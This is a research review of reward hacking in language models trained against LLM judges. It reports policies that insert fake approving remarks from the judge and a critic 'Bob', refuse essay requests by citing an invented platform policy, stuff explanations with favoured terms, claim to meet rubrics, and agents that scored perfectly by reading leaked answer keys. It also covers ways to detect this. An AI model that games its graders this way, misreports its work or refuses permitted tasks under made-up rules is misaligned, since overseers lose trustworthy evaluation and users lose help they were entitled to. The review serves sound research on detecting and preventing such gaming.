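where the true-positive rate is the share of correct answers it accepts. Neither rate can exceed 1, so the pass rate can exceed accuracy by at most 1 − accuracy. At 21% accuracy the gap can reach 79 points, and it reached 73.5. When Zhou let the 4-billion-parameter policy reason, it solved 84% of the problems, which left room for 16 points, and the gap was 8.6. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions where the policy was already 89% accurate, the judge showed no inflation at all. Developers should therefore expect the most trouble on tasks their policy usually gets wrong, and those are often the tasks they most want to train on.

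*Competence, Not Accuracy* (Zhou, 2026) tested a judge that solved 93% of the problems correctly on its own. When grading, it had a false-positive rate of 0.719, even though Zhou had told it to recompute each answer and reject if uncertain. The paper starts from the hypothesis that a judge without a reference can grade only by solving the problem itself and comparing answers. If the judge had done this independently, it could have accepted a wrong answer only by making the same mistake, so its false-positive rate could have been at most about 0.07. Its solution must have been drifting towards the one it was reading, an effect known as anchoring.

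Zhou removed most of the anchoring with a small change to the procedure, requiring the judge to write down its own answer before making any comparison. The false-positive rate fell to 0.012 with the policy's answer still in view, and was the same when the judge solved the problem without seeing that answer. Zhou then used the blind version as the training reward, and it accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. This prevented the hacking, but the policy's accuracy in mathematics again stayed flat.

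Having the judge write its own solution first works only if the judge can solve the task. On programming problems, this helped an 8-billion-parameter judge but made a 1.7-billion-parameter one slightly worse, because most of the smaller judge's solutions were wrong. The method also needs a short answer to compare, which an essay doesn't have. Zhou's judge was so much better than the policy only because the policy wasn't allowed to reason.

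The same inflation appears without any training. Zhou had Qwen3-1.7B write 16 programs for each of 120 problems and kept the one it judged best. With one program per problem, the judge's pass rate was 20 points above the true one. With 16 to choose from, the gap was 59 points, while the share of chosen programs that passed their tests rose only from 27% to 29%. Zhou cites an earlier paper by Pan, He and colleagues, *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (2024), which found that a judge's scores inflated when one model wrote, graded and revised its own drafts. Researchers call this in-context reward hacking because the model adapts to the judge through the text in its context.

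### Answers that contain their own verdict

The most detailed account from a large laboratory comes from Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind. In their baseline experiment, a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class policy trained with no opponent against a smaller, frozen judge, Flash Lite. The problems resembled those in AIME, an American mathematics competition. The judge saw the problem and the written solution, but neither the correct answer nor the policy's hidden reasoning. The judge could solve about 66% of the problems itself. The policy started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

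In three runs with different random seeds, the reward kept rising after accuracy on unseen problems had begun to decline. Kenton and colleagues also tracked the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the answer key, using a coefficient that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. The correlation fell steadily during training.

About 90% of the policy's answers contained remarks in the voice of the judge or a critic 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by the 60% mark. The answers also took on an authoritative tone and relied on unproved shortcuts.

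The judge's behaviour also changed, although its weights didn't. Its written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500, and they increasingly repeated the policy's steps and accepted unsupported claims. Freezing a judge fixes how it responds to a given text, but the policy writes that text and can apparently learn to do so in a way that makes the judge check less.

In one published example, the policy answered 128 to a counting problem whose correct answer is 704. A boss adds nine letters in order to a pile during the day, and a secretary types them from the top. Letter 8 has been typed by lunch, and the problem asks how many typing orders are possible for the afternoon. The policy assumed that letter 9 would always be next, so it counted only the 2⁷ possible sets of leftover letters from 1 to 7. But letter 9 can arrive at any time, or may already be typed. If k of the first seven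 letters remain, there are k + 1 places for letter 9 in the order, plus the case where it is already typed, for a total of k + 2 orders. Adding these up over all the possible sets of leftover letters gives 704.

The judge's instructions told it to ignore persuasive language and presented the task as a debate against an absent opponent called Bob, who would win if the answer was wrong. After writing its solution, the policy added reactions from Bob and the judge. It had Bob confirm each step, concluded that "Bob can't find flaws", had the judge find the logic clean, and predicted an "easy win". The real judge retold the argument, called the reasoning sound and accepted the answer, 128. Its retelling put letter 9 last, although the policy had put it first, so the judge can't have followed the solution closely.

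The impersonation may not have been what fooled the judge. Once nearly every answer contains such remarks, they no longer distinguish accepted answers from rejected ones, and the shortcut about letter 9 might have passed without them. Much of the added text also reads like scratch notes that ended up in the answer. Kenton and colleagues write that they can't explain in detail why and when the hacking arises. Debate, in which a second player criticizes each solution, prevented most of the hacking. Having the policy write short numbered steps, which should have made checking easier, lowered accuracy and worsened the hacking.

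The habits also carried over easily to new problems. When the judge supplied the reward, the policy scored nearly as well on unseen problems as on those it trained on. The gap was much larger when the reward came from the answer key. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a judge's weaknesses vary little between questions, whereas mathematical skill is more specific to the question. If so, a policy could learn to hack everywhere from a few prompts on which hacking works. Su's policy fits this idea, since the layout it learned on HotpotQA also worked on SimpleQA.

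Other policies have learned to grade themselves in plainer ways. The model that Liu and colleagues trained against a 4-billion-parameter judge learned to refuse requests by citing an invented policy. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), a policy trained on rubric scores increasingly claimed that its answers met the rubric, even when they lacked the derivation the question asked for. By step 600, all eight answers received full rubric credit in 41.2% of the groups. Because the rubric scores within such a group are identical, they can no longer steer the policy away from empty claims.

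An answer can also mislead a judge by leaving out criticism. In *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, Biddulph and Carroll (2026) asked Qwen3-30B to link two words through a chain in which each neighbouring pair occurs in a common phrase, and to list every reason a pair might be invalid. GPT-5-mini read the whole response and graded each pair, so honest criticism could lower the model's score. When linking "deep" with "nowhere" in an honest response, the model used "down" as the middle word and noted that "down nowhere" was questionable. In a hacking response, it used "in" and called both "deep in" and "in nowhere" valid.

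Biddulph and Carroll trained some policies in the usual way, but for others they changed only the system prompt, using a program called GEPA. In each round, a stronger model reads a batch of responses with their rewards and rewrites the prompt. GEPA keeps the new prompt if it earns a higher reward on the same batch. The researchers measured true reward by grading the chains with all commentary removed and by checking separately for genuine self-criticism. Across this task and two others, prompt optimization generally raised the hacking rate and lowered the true reward. However, the models that rewrote the prompts seemed reluctant to suggest hacks, so the researchers explicitly asked for hacks to get these results. The experiment therefore shows that a prompt alone can produce this kind of gaming, but it provides little evidence about how often gaming would arise unasked.

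### Words the judge rewards

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, by Vansh Wahi, reports a case in which an optimizer exploited a judge without being asked to. Wahi used a second language model to optimize the prompt of an agent that reviews contracts. Part of the score came from a judge that compared the agent's explanation of each problem with a human reviewer's. The optimizer found that the judge gave a lot of weight to certain technical terms, and added an instruction to open every explanation with a set passage full of them. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, while the agent became no better at finding problems. The test suites of this type had at most 19 cases each, so the exact percentages mean little, but repeated runs typically differed by only one case, far less than this increase.

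A similar habit appeared in ChatGPT. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) explains why the company's models kept mentioning goblins and gremlins. ChatGPT used the word "goblin" 175% more often after the launch of GPT-5.1. OpenAI traced the habit to a reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality that users could select. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, this reward scored answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than other answers to the same problem.

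The Nerdy personality produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. OpenAI applied the reward only when training with the Nerdy prompt, yet mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without that prompt. The company suspects a feedback loop, since it had reused some of the model's outputs as training examples for later stages. It removed the reward and filtered the data, but GPT-5.5 was already in training and showed the same tendency.

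OpenAI hasn't said whether the reward came from a prompted judge or a learned reward model, so this case isn't evidence for or against either. It also didn't measure any loss of quality, so the goblins are an example of a biased reward but don't quite meet the definition of reward hacking. They do show how long a harmless-looking bias can last, since OpenAI first saw the pattern clearly in November 2025 and found the cause only after it had released GPT-5.4 and begun training the next model.

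### Noticing it without an answer key

Su and Zhou could expose the gaming because their questions had known answers. Without known answers, a common check is to use a second judge. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) grades the policy every 20 steps on prompts unlike those in training, once with the training judge and once with a stronger judge from another model family. It tracks the "overclaim fraction", the share of rubric criteria that the training judge marks as met and the stronger judge rejects. A rising fraction is a good reason to stop and read the answers, but a flat one doesn't rule out gaming, because some exploits work on both judges. When Zhou required judges from three families to agree, they still accepted 55% of the trained policy's wrong answers.

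Changing what the judge has to do can help more. To measure how much credit came from unsupported claims of correctness, *OPD Before RL* searched answers for phrases that make such claims and had Qwen3-32B regrade the answers that contained them. The judge had to quote the lines that supported each criterion about content and could give no credit for the claim alone. The search covers only phrases chosen in advance, so it can miss claims worded differently.

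Wahi includes in each test suite a case that no honest agent can pass, so a perfect score indicates cheating. The idea came by accident, after some agents scored 47 out of 47 on a suite with a faulty case, whose answer key required them to flag a full stop as a serious violation. They had found the answer key in cached files. Without access to those files, one of these agents scored 68.1%. An impossible case can detect the use of leaked answers, but it wouldn't detect the stuffed explanations, which needed no answer key.

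When the optimizer changes only a prompt, a developer can read what it has learned. Biddulph and Carroll found that prompts which caused frequent hacking usually described the hack in plain words, and did so more reliably than the written reasoning of policies trained to hack by reinforcement learning. Deleting those passages reduced the hacking and raised the true reward. They suggest running prompt optimization on a new training task first, to find its loopholes. Reinforcement learning took 20 to 160 times as many model responses as prompt optimization.

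Developers can also test the judge directly by changing an answer in a way that shouldn't affect its grade and checking whether the grade changes. Su's reformatting test did this after the model had already gamed its judge. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* did it before training, using an untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases. Paraphrasing an answer changed the rubric score by only about one point. Naming a specific item without analysing it raised the score considerably, while naming just the general topic earned nothing. The test therefore showed how much the policy would gain from name-dropping before it had learned to do it.

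Tests that reword an answer or strip its headers and then judge it again work best when the exploit lies in the presentation. If a solution contains a wrong sum, it will still be wrong after these changes, and a judge that missed the mistake the first time may well miss it again.

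## Whether a more capable judge holds out longer

Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind hypothesized that strong optimization will find flaws in any fixed provider of reward, "no matter how intelligent", unless something added to the training prevents it. They proposed this after every policy they trained alone against a judge learned to hack it. If they are right, using a judge that makes fewer mistakes won't be enough to stop policies from exploiting it.

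No single experiment can refute the hypothesis, since a judge that holds out for one run might fail in a longer one. But experiments can measure how much longer a more capable judge holds out, and whether the policy learns anything useful in the extra time.

A judge can be more capable because it is larger, because it is better at telling right answers from wrong ones, or because it reasons before giving its verdict. Experiments often change more than one of these at once. Kenton and colleagues, for example, weakened their judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than fifty words, which made it unlikely to solve the problems on its own. The policy then hacked the judge faster, so capability helped, but this comparison can't show which aspect of capability mattered.

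### Larger judges and more accurate judges

Wang tested judge size and accuracy most directly, using eight frozen judges with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters and two policies with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. The task was GSM8K, and the judges had no reference answer and gave verdicts without reasoning. Accuracy means AUC, the probability that the judge scores a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one (0.5 is chance). Wang measured it on each policy's own answers before training. The table compares it with the fooled fraction in steps 101 to 150. The fooled fraction is 0 before training and 1 when the judge accepts every wrong answer.

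| Judge | AUC, 0.5B policy | Fooled fraction, 0.5B policy | AUC, 1.5B policy | Fooled fraction, 1.5B policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.885 | 0.37 | 0.873 | 0.41 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.844 | 0.82 | 0.808 | 0.65 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.842 | 0.67 | – | – |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.829 | 0.85 | – | – |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.762 | 0.83 | 0.697 | 0.80 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 0.759 | 0.99 | – | – |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.740 | 0.98 | 0.677 | 0.97 |
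| Qwen3-0.6B | – | – | 0.702 | 0.98 |

Over the 12 pairs of policy and judge, the rank correlation between AUC and the fooled fraction was −0.69, so policies tended to fool the more accurate judges less. The 95% interval is wide, from −0.94 to −0.14, and probably still too narrow, because the calculation treats the pairs as independent even though they share judges and policies.

The judge's size also mattered, but mostly within a model family. In the Qwen2.5, Llama and OLMo-2 families, the policy fooled the larger judge less. Size was a poor predictor across families. The three judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters ended at 0.37, 0.67 and 0.85, and the worst of them did no better than a Qwen judge less than half its size.

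Even the best judge in the table, Qwen2.5-7B, was accepting 47% of the smaller policy's wrong answers and 54% of the larger one's by steps 101 to 150. At step 57, it accepted a wrong answer from the larger policy with a score of 0.82 out of 1. The policy had correctly worked out that three children drew 5, 8 and 28 pictures, but added these up to 31 instead of 41.

Wang found little sign that a better judge lets through only subtler mistakes. The strongest judge seems to miss the same kinds of mistakes as the others, but less often. In samples of 40 accepted answers for each Qwen2.5 judge, the first error was an arithmetic slip in 10 cases for the 1.5-billion-parameter judge, 12 for the 3-billion one and 9 for the 7-billion one. More often, the policy had set the problem up wrongly.

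The exploits that worked on better judges carried over to another model somewhat more. Wang gave Llama-3.2-3B the wrong answers that had fooled each Qwen2.5 judge. Those that had fooled the smallest judge hardly fooled it at all, while those that had fooled the two larger ones partly did, with fooled fractions of 0.07 to 0.36. (Some of the answers from the 7-billion-parameter judge's runs were actually correct and the software had misread them, so that range is uncertain.)

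### A better judge limited the damage

The policies gained almost nothing from training against any of these judges. On 200 held-out problems, no policy-judge pair's average accuracy rose by more than 4 percentage points at any point in training. Accuracy fell sharply under the weakest judges, dropping from 33% to 2% for the smaller policy under OLMo-2-1B. Under Qwen2.5-7B, both policies finished with about the same accuracy as they started with.

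Flat accuracy could mean that either the judge or the training recipe was bad. To check, Wang repeated the recipe with the answer key as the reward, in two runs per policy. After 150 steps, the larger policy had gained 5.4 percentage points (95% interval 1.3 to 9.6), so the judge was the problem for that policy. The smaller policy gained 2.2 points (−1.5 to 5.9), which is not distinguishable from zero. The recipe may have been too short to improve it with any grader.

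With Qwen2.5-3B as judge, the training logs showed the larger policy's accuracy on randomly sampled answers rising by 23 points in 50 steps. When Wang had the policy always choose its most probable next token, the gain was only 3.5 points, with an interval that includes zero. The policy had mostly become more consistent in giving the answers it already favoured. The same thing happened early in the runs with the answer key, so it isn't a sign of hacking, but a developer who watched only the sampled answers would greatly overestimate how much the policy was learning.

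Other studies also found that a larger judge helps but doesn't solve the problem. Liu and colleagues trained policies against judges of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters that graded without reasoning. Larger judges generally delayed the hacking and let the policy reach a higher peak, but every policy eventually hacked its judge. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* reports that neither stronger judges nor training directly against a group of judges closed the gap between passing answers and correct ones. Ackermann and colleagues found that a weaker judge with gradient regularization could match a stronger judge without it. Changing the optimizer can therefore help as much as using a better judge, which fits the hypothesis's emphasis on adding something to the training.

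### The judge's skill, or its lead over the policy

Kenton and colleagues write that hacking gets worse precisely when the judge is weaker than the policy. If how long a judge lasts depends on its lead over the policy, developers will need a better judge every time they have a better policy, whereas if it depends only on the judge's own skill, they can keep using a good enough judge as policies improve.

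Wang set out to separate the two accounts, defining the capability gap as

gap = logit(judge's AUC) − logit(policy's accuracy), where logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

In two comparisons, the judge with the larger gap over its policy was fooled sooner, contrary to what we would expect if the gap determined how long a judge lasts. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge had a gap of 1.69 + 0.71 = 2.40 over the smaller policy, and its fooled fraction reached 0.5 at about step 26. The 7-billion-parameter judge had a gap of only about 1.5 over the larger policy, which is a much better solver, but its fooled fraction did not reach 0.5 until about step 90. In the other comparison, which Wang chose in advance, onset came at step 19 for a gap of 1.76 and at step 37 for a gap of 0.99.

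These contrasts are striking, but there are only two. Across all 12 pairs, later onset (measured at a fooled fraction of 0.3) had a correlation of 0.51 with the judge's AUC and 0.15 with the gap, and both intervals include zero. AUC predicted depth better than the gap did, but even there Wang couldn't formally separate the two predictors.

A more serious problem is that these experiments barely test the case Kenton and colleagues had in mind, in which a weak model grades a strong one. In 11 of the 12 pairs, the judge was at least as large as the policy. In the other, a 0.6-billion-parameter judge graded the 1.5-billion-parameter policy, but the judge could solve the problems nearly as well, getting 58.5% right against the policy's 61%. The policy fooled this judge almost completely, as it did the judge of its own size.

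Kenton and colleagues' experiment with a weakened judge also doesn't show whether the judge's own skill or its skill relative to the policy matters. Turning off the judge's reasoning lowered both, so either could explain the faster hacking. The gap between judge and policy may well matter more once the policy can write solutions that the judge can't follow. Testing that would require several policies of very different strength, all stronger than the same judge.

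### Judges that reason before grading

Liu and colleagues compared judges that reason with judges that don't on general instructions, which have no answer key, using gpt-oss-120b as the gold judge. The non-reasoning judges learned only from the gold judge's grades. The reasoning judges first learned to imitate its written reasoning, then learned through reinforcement learning to match its grades. Liu and colleagues trained three policies of 4 to 8 billion parameters for up to 1,200 steps and had the gold judge grade the policies' answers to 1,000 held-out prompts.

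Reasoning judges appeared to work much better than non-reasoning ones. Almost every policy eventually got close to the top grade of 9 from the judge it trained against. For policies trained against non-reasoning judges, the gold judge's grades ended up low, and a KL penalty didn't help. For those trained against reasoning judges with 4 and 8 billion parameters, the gold judge's grades rose too, slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then fast.

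Liu and colleagues then read more than 100 answers from the Llama policy trained against the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, and all of them used the same strategy. In one example, a user had asked for at least 350 words on which habits to change to become successful. The model refused on the grounds that "platform policy" forbade writing essays. It added a line marking the end of the response, and below that a note saying that the response had correctly refused the task. It then made up the text of a platform policy that banned essays, personal development plans and advice on habits.

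The gold judge gave this answer a 9. Its reasoning treated the invented rules as real, described the refusal as correct, and reported no adversarial content. The grading prompt had instructed it to check whether an answer was "adversarially crafted to achieve a high score" and to treat any such answer as very poor. Liu and colleagues then rewrote the prompt to target this trick and added rules to the system message, but the gold judge still failed to detect it.

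The trick also worked on Arena-Hard, which has different prompts and uses GPT-4.1 to compare each answer with one from a baseline model. The Llama policy scored 89.6% on creative writing, just above DeepSeek-R1 and well above Gemini 2.5, both far larger models, but only 39.1% on the hard technical prompts. A policy trained against a reasoning judge that compared answers in pairs scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on the technical prompts. It had learned to add requirements to the user's request that its own answer met. GPT-4.1 tended to treat these requirements as the user's and marked the baseline's answer down for ignoring them. The two Qwen policies did not reach this level, and Liu and colleagues attribute this to differences between the base models.

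The policy still learned to exploit the reasoning judges, but more slowly. With the smallest judges, of 1.7 billion parameters, the training reward rose more slowly when the judge reasoned, and the policy's grades from the gold judge peaked higher and declined less. Among the 8-billion-parameter judges, one that wrote about 43 tokens of reasoning was exploited sooner than one that wrote about 200. Reasoning also takes compute, and Liu and colleagues gave the reasoning judges as many GPUs as the policy.

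### When the gold standard is also a model

A gold judge also has biases. If the policy finds an answer that both judges overrate, both scores rise, and on a graph this looks the same as real improvement. The gold judge rated the Llama policy that refused to write essays as one of the best in the study.

The judges' agreement with the gold judge can't explain why training against the reasoning judges led the policy to a flaw the gold judge shared, while training against the non-reasoning judges didn't. The table gives this agreement on fixed data, as Krippendorff's alpha times 100 (100 is perfect, 0 is chance).

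| Judge | Agreement with gold judge | Gold judge's grades for the trained policies |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning, given the gold judge's rubrics | 89.7 | rise, then fall |
| 8B, imitates the gold judge's reasoning | 89.3 | end high |
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | rise, then fall |
| 8B, reasoning learned by reinforcement only | 86.0 | rise, then fall |
| 4B, imitates the gold judge's reasoning | 85.9 | end high |
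| 4B, reasoning learned by reinforcement only | 85.1 | rise, then fall |

The 4-billion-parameter judge that imitated the gold judge's reasoning agreed with the gold judge less than three of the judges whose policies collapsed did. Unlike the other judges, the two successful ones had learned from the gold judge's detailed reasoning, and Liu and colleagues conclude that such supervision may be critical to making a good judge. A less flattering explanation is that a judge that copies another model's reasoning also copies its weaknesses, so a trick that works on the copy works on the original. Copying can't fully explain the result, since the trick also worked on GPT-4.1, which played no part in the training. Either way, the high grades in the right-hand column are evidence of a shared weakness and not of a robust judge.

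An answer key can be incomplete or occasionally wrong, but persuasive wording in a policy's answers can't change it. Such wording might sway a model used as the gold standard, so in that case someone has to read the answers.

### Reasoning judges that trained worse policies

Raychev and colleagues got the opposite result on short stories. Their gold judge was a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model fine-tuned on 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories, with readers' votes as labels. It gave a verdict without reasoning and agreed with the votes on 79% of held-out pairs. They used its verdicts to train smaller judges of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They trained answer-only judges on examples to name the better story, and used reinforcement learning to train thinking judges, which reasoned first and were rewarded for naming the right one.

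Raychev and colleagues then trained policies of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters with online DPO, in which the current policy writes two stories for each prompt, the judge picks one, and the update makes the chosen story more likely relative to the other. They ranked the policies by Elo, a rating computed from many pairwise verdicts of the gold judge.

Thinking judges were more accurate than answer-only judges at every size on fixed pairs of stories, but training against answer-only judges produced the policy with the higher peak in seven of eight matched settings. The exception was the smallest policy. The average lead was 126 Elo points, or a win rate of about 67%. Policies trained against thinking judges also declined more after their peak, losing an average of 130 points by the end, compared with 60 for those trained against answer-only judges. In one run with a thinking judge, the policy's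 rating by its own judge rose from 1,808 to 1,972 between steps 320 and 460, while its gold rating fell from 803 to 501.

The count of seven out of eight makes the result look stronger than it is. Each setting has one training run per kind of judge, and the 95% interval for the lead excludes zero in only five of the eight. Those intervals account for the sampling of comparisons but not for variation between training runs.

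The gold judge's preferences may also be idiosyncratic. In the setting where policy and judge both had 4 billion parameters, 94% of the stories from the best answer-only policy began with the same line. Raychev and colleagues also had a much larger Qwen3 model compare the best policies of each kind in two settings. Based on the gold ratings, the answer-only policies should have won roughly 68% of these comparisons in one setting and 82% in the other, but they won 17 of 40 and 25 of 40. So few comparisons prove little, but they suggest that much of the lead may be specific to the gold judge.

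### Why the two studies disagree

The two experiments differ in nearly everything besides the question.

| | Liu and colleagues | Raychev and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Task | general instructions | short stories |
| Gold judge | gpt-oss-120b, reasons first | fine-tuned Qwen3-32B, answers directly |
| How reasoning judges learned | imitation of the gold judge's reasoning, then reinforcement | reinforcement on verdicts only |
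| Policy training | GRPO, usually without a KL penalty | online DPO |
| Length | up to 1,200 steps | about 460 steps |
| Favoured by the gold judge | policies from reasoning judges | policies from answer-only judges |

The way the reasoning judges were trained probably explains the most. Raychev and colleagues' reasoning judges never saw reasoning from the gold judge, because it produced none. Liu and colleagues trained two judges in much the same way, by reinforcement learning alone, and the policies hacked both, as they did the non-reasoning judges. In both studies, reasoning that a judge learned only from being rewarded for correct verdicts gave no lasting protection.

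The gold judges may also have favoured policies trained against judges like themselves. In each study, the policies the gold judge rated highest were trained against judges of its own type, reasoning judges where it reasoned and answer-only judges where it didn't. Raychev and colleagues raise a version of this concern. They suspect that on unfamiliar text, fine-tuned judges fall back on the preferences of the models they came from. If so, an answer-only judge and an answer-only gold judge would share those preferences. Having a gold judge of the other type grade the same policies would be a simple test, but neither study did this.

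Timing may also explain why the results differ. The strategy of inventing rules took 700 to 1,000 steps to succeed, and Raychev and colleagues' runs ended well before that. Those researchers also ranked policies mainly by their peak, whereas the policies trained with Liu and colleagues' non-reasoning judges collapsed after peaking. An answer-only judge might therefore be the better choice for a short run that a developer can stop at the right moment, but a bad one for a long run. However, a developer can't know when to stop without a trustworthy gold measure.

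### Accuracy on fixed data and usefulness as a reward

In both studies, choosing a judge by testing it on fixed data would have led to the wrong choice. Raychev and colleagues found this even among versions of a single judge. They saved a 4-billion-parameter thinking judge at several points during training and trained a policy against each version. The version from step 300 was more accurate on fixed pairs than the one from step 250 (82.3% versus 79.2%), but the earlier version produced the better policy.

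Part of the reason is that benchmarks measure accuracy on other models' outputs, while in training the scorer is applied only to what the current policy writes, as *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) points out. If the two differ a lot, benchmark accuracy can be misleading. This applies to scalar reward models as much as to judges. *RewardBench 2* (2025) found that its accuracy scores predicted very well how useful a reward model was for best-of-n selection. For reinforcement learning, it mattered whether the policy and the reward model came from the same line of models, which an accuracy score doesn't measure.

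Which pairs the judge gets wrong also matters, even if the number of errors stays the same. In DPO, the loss on a pair of answers is −log σ(βΔ), where σ is the logistic function, Δ measures how much more the policy favours the better answer than it did at the start, and β sets the strength of the regularization. If the judge picks the wrong answer, the loss becomes −log σ(−βΔ), and the gradient changes by exactly β∇Δ. An error therefore does little harm on a pair where ∇Δ is small and a lot of harm where it is large, but accuracy counts both errors the same.

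A judge can be accurate and still give the policy almost nothing to learn from. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared judges on science questions, including "probes", which read a score from a language model's internal activations instead of its written verdict. The 8-billion-parameter probe was highly accurate on fixed data, but late in training it gave nearly the same reward to all four answers in every group the researchers examined. GRPO learns only from reward differences within a group, so these rewards provided little training signal. A 1.7-billion-parameter probe gave more varied rewards within groups and produced the policy that GPT-4o graded highest. The researchers examined only eight groups per judge, but the mechanism follows from how GRPO works.

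Fixed tests can understate the advantage of a more capable judge. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) found that among judges with similar accuracy on fixed data, the more capable ones lost less accuracy during training. Reasoning gave mixed results.

*Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) reports the most favorable result for fixed judges. It trained Qwen3-1.7B against a judge whose scores had been adjusted to match the actual probability that an answer was correct. Over the 25,600 answers in a run, the average reward never exceeded the policy's true accuracy, and longer answers earned no extra reward. The run was long enough to be a meaningful test, since Wang's larger policy needed fewer than 6,000 answers to exploit Qwen2.5-7B on half of the available cases.

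It isn't clear that calibration prevented hacking. Without the adjustment, the same model gave correct answers too little reward, so it showed no sign of hacking on this measure either. An average can also hide a growing number of accepted mistakes if the judge under-rewards correct answers at the same time. And training used only 25,600 answers, compared with more than a million in Liu and colleagues' longest runs. The result is an exception to the pattern in Kenton and colleagues' runs, but their hypothesis is about strong optimization, so a longer run against the same judge would be a much better test of it.

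## Errors that an accurate judge does not remove

A more capable judge usually delays hacking, but it only helps with mistakes in judging. If the judge's instructions leave out something important, a judge that follows them perfectly still rewards bad answers. A judge can also be accurate overall but make most of its mistakes on one kind of question, and the policy may learn to exploit those mistakes consistently.

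In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues at the data company Scale AI distinguished the judge's mistakes from gaps in its instructions. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions, and each question had its own rubric. The judge was GPT-4o-mini in some runs and the stronger gpt-oss-120b in others. A panel of three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the same answers but was not used in training.

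### Credit that the panel rejects

To separate hacking from honest improvement, Mahmoud and colleagues checked the policy every 25 steps and looked only at the criteria that the judge had newly marked as met since the last check:

exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel models reject / weight of all newly credited criteria

One panel model's approval is enough to clear a credit, so the measure is conservative.

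| Training judge | Subject | Agreement with panel before training | Exploitation rate during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | medicine | 82.9% | rises from 39% to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | science | 75.8% | rises from 63% to 75% |
| gpt-oss-120b | medicine | 92.1% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| gpt-oss-120b | science | 92.1% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The rise is the sign of hacking, because it means the policy was moving towards answers that this judge overrates. The rise was almost the same for policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters trained against GPT-4o-mini on the medical questions, although the panel scored their answers higher.

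The policies also scored differently on HealthBench, which uses physician-written rubrics. The untrained model scored 21.4. The policy trained against GPT-4o-mini peaked at 29.3 at step 200 and fell to 27.7 by step 450. The policy trained against gpt-oss-120b scored 31.6 at step 450, close to its peak.

Mahmoud and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to work out why a judge had given undeserved credit in each of 53,447 cases. The errors fell into three groups. In 36.0% of cases, the criterion had several parts and the answer met only some of them. In 34.6%, the answer never stated the required claim or reason, and the judge inferred it from context. In 29.4%, the answer covered the right topic or a related concept but not the specific point. The better judge, gpt-oss-120b, made about a seventh as many of these errors as GPT-4o-mini, but in nearly the same proportions. The proportions hardly changed during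 training.

The exploitation rates for gpt-oss-120b may partly reflect errors by the panel. On a separate set of answers graded by human experts, gpt-oss-120b matched the experts about as well as each panel model did, so it is not always wrong when it disagrees with the panel. Each combination of judge and subject also had only one training run.

### What the rubric leaves out

The panel models also compared the medical policy trained against gpt-oss-120b with the untrained model. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they did not. The table gives their average ratings without the rubric, on a scale of 1 to 7.

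| Quality | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Answers grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters. About 90% of the rubric weight rewards including something, so adding material nearly always raises the score. The largest gain was in safety disclaimers, where the share of criteria met rose from 26% to 60%. Answers that met more of the criteria that reward inclusion also tended to contain more false claims. The proportion of claims that were false did not rise, so the additional errors seem to come mainly from the answers containing more claims.

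The instructions for judging without the rubric asked about conciseness and told the models to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate answer, so different instructions might have given the original model a smaller lead. On HealthBench's questions, the trained model's overall rating fell by only 0.24 points. Mahmoud and colleagues also didn't train with a rebalanced rubric, so their explanation for the decline is plausible but not directly tested.

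A better judge reduced the decline in quality but did not eliminate it. By GPT-5.4's ratings, overall quality in medicine fell by 2.26 points after training against GPT-4o-mini and by 0.95 after training against the better judge, gpt-oss-120b. In science it fell by 1.65 and 0.31. The remaining decline needs a different remedy. Gupta and Joshi (2026) similarly conclude in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of reward errors, that a better judge corrects wrong verdicts but not wrong criteria. They cite an experiment in which policies scored 35.9 on HealthBench when the rubric writer had seen a reference answer and 32.0 when it had not.

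### A stopping signal from the policy itself

Running a frontier panel throughout training is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper signal, the self-internalization gap, which uses only the policy's own probabilities. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt and sample ten answers to each of 300 questions. The same policy then computes how probable those answers are with and without the rubric:

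gap = average of [log p(answer | question) − log p(answer | question, rubric)], per token

The gap is normally negative, because the policy could see the rubric when it wrote the answers. As the gap approaches zero, the policy's ordinary answers become more like those it writes when it can see the rubric.

In all four main runs, the gap closely followed the panel's score, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97. Under GPT-4o-mini, the gap and the panel's score both peaked in mid-training, while the judge's own score kept rising almost to the end. Across three policy sizes, stopping where the gap was closest to zero lost at most 0.13% of panel reward. Stopping at the judge's highest score lost 0.45% to 1.81%, so using the gap to decide when to stop made only a small difference in these runs.

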